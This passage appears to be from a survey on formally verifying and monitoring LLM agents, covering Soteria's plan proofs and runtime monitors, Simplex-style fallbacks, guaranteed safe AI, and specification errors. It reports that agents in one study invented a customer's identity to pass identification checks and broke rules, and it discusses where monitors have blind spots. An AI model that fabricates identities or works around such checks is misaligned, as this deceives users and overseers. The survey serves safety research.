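Many agent checkers have no fallback. They only reject actions, and the agent has to find another way. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models on airline and shop tasks. The same model acted as agent and verifier, with different prompts. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions (the paper also describes this figure as a share of runs), but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. Many invented a customer's identity to pass the identification step. After a block, agents finished the task at most 21% of the time.

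The design had a weakness that Simplex avoids. If the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. Sah and colleagues did this to keep the runs going, and they counted any resulting violations.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a checked plan to return to. Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan with branches for different tool results. Dafny, a program verifier, then tries to prove that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules. For example, if an airline forbids cancelling a booking that the passenger has already partly flown, a plan that cancels without checking for this fails the proof, and the model has to repair it before the agent acts. During the task, a monitor also checks every tool call, because the agent may depart from the plan and some plans are only partly verified.

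This resembles Black-Box Simplex, which also stores a checked plan. But a car that follows its stored plan is safe without further decisions, while Soteria's plan, at least in its normal mode, is advice that helps the agent finish its task. Soteria's safety comes from the monitor's ability to refuse actions.

The plan can also enforce rules that blocking alone can't. Suppose an agent must read a file back after writing it, to confirm that the contents are right. A monitor that only blocks actions can't make the agent do this. Soteria requires every successful path in the plan to include the reading step, and checks at the end that no required step is still outstanding.

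With Soteria, none of the four models tested broke its rules in any of the 207 tasks, as we should expect, because the monitor blocks any call that would break them. The gain in completed tasks is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of shop tasks succeeded without a violation, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternatives. On long computer tasks, the figure was 18.6%, compared with 11.6% without any checks. But the unchecked model finished 30.2% of those tasks when runs that broke rules are included, so enforcing the rules still reduced the number of tasks completed.

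Proof plays a different role in each of these systems:

| System | Source of the rules | What reads the situation | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | people or a model | code written by people or a model | none |
| ShieldAgent | a model | a model with tools | of individual facts, not the final verdict |
| VeriGuard | a model, with human review | a model | the policy program meets its conditions |
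| Agent-C | people or a model | tool records and database | each call obeys the rules |
| Soteria | a model, corrected by people | tool records | the plan and each call obey the rules |

### Designs for larger systems

Some proposals apply Simplex to much larger systems. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of agents for engineering and operations. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and established physics software makes the final decision. In aerodynamics, the workflow raised the share of simulations that reached a stable answer from under 1% to 74% on previously unseen aircraft shapes. This is evidence that the workflow is useful, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The physics software has been tested against known results but not verified. Several parts of the design for controlling a nuclear reactor are still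 research goals.

Other work is at an earlier stage. Zheng and colleagues set out a research agenda in which language models help build a system but a Simplex layer supervises it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues for separate contracts at three levels of an agent. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system with a formal guarantee that covers an agent's whole task. Soteria, which came out later, partly addresses this by verifying plans, but only against rules that someone has written down.

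### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the most ambitious version of this idea, a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The braking car is a small example. Its world model is the equations of motion, its specification is "don't hit the wall", and its proof is the induction about the recoverable set.

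Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple, around this idea. The plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, use AI to find solutions together with their proofs, and test the results in particular industries, rather than to prove a general-purpose chatbot safe.

The main objection is that nobody can specify harm completely or model the world well enough. The proof may be sound, but the total risk also includes the ways in which its premises could be wrong:

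P(harm) ≤ ε + P(world model is wrong) + P(specification misses the harm)

Here ε is the risk that the proof allows within the world model. If ε is one in a million but each of the other terms is one in a hundred, the bound is about 2%, and a better proof will hardly change it.

Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen, just as the car's decision module allows for the learned driver accelerating as hard as it can. A specification can also forbid more than the harm itself. "Send nothing outside the company" is much easier to check than "send nothing harmful", and it prevents many of the same disasters. A monitor can also check for signs that the world no longer fits the model, and start a fallback if it finds them.

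These replies work well for a database or a power grid, where engineers can list the important variables and a cautious rule leaves the system useful. They are much weaker for an agent that negotiates, gives advice or writes software for strangers. A world model broad enough to cover everything people might do in response would rule out so few outcomes that a guarantee could be proved only by forbidding almost every action. A monitor doesn't solve this, because it can detect only changes that somebody thought to measure. For such an agent, the realistic aim is to guarantee a few specific things, such as that the backups survive.

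### Cheaper proofs

Guarantees of this kind used to take a lot of work because experts had to write the proofs. Language models now do much of that work. A model can make mistakes, but the proof checker rejects incorrect proofs, so nobody has to trust the model. Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in a standard test, 16 percentage points more than the previous best.

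Proofs are becoming cheap enough to write for a single task. With a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria verified 65 of 68 plans within its retry limit, using a library of smaller, previously verified plans for standard procedures such as refunds. Without the library, it verified 38 of 60. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80 on average with Soteria, compared with $0.32 without any checks. An engineer could use the same methods to re-verify a fallback controller or a backup checker after every update.

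The specification is harder to automate, because no proof checker can determine whether it matches what people meant. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. The translations were syntactically valid 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the proof won't catch any translation mistakes they still make.

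The risk is greater when one model writes both the program and its specification. For example, a model asked to write a backup checker might specify only that the checker must refuse a deletion when there is no backup. A program that refuses every deletion satisfies this, and so does one that counts a copy on the same disk as a backup. One precaution is to list, before seeing the specification, some deletions the checker should allow and some it should refuse, and then test the specification against them. Another is to break the program deliberately and see whether the proof fails. If it doesn't, the specification doesn't cover the broken part.

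For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules, and the researchers compared them with the written policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three task sets and produced 24 to 41 formulas per set. The researchers later audited the results and still found wrong or missing rules.
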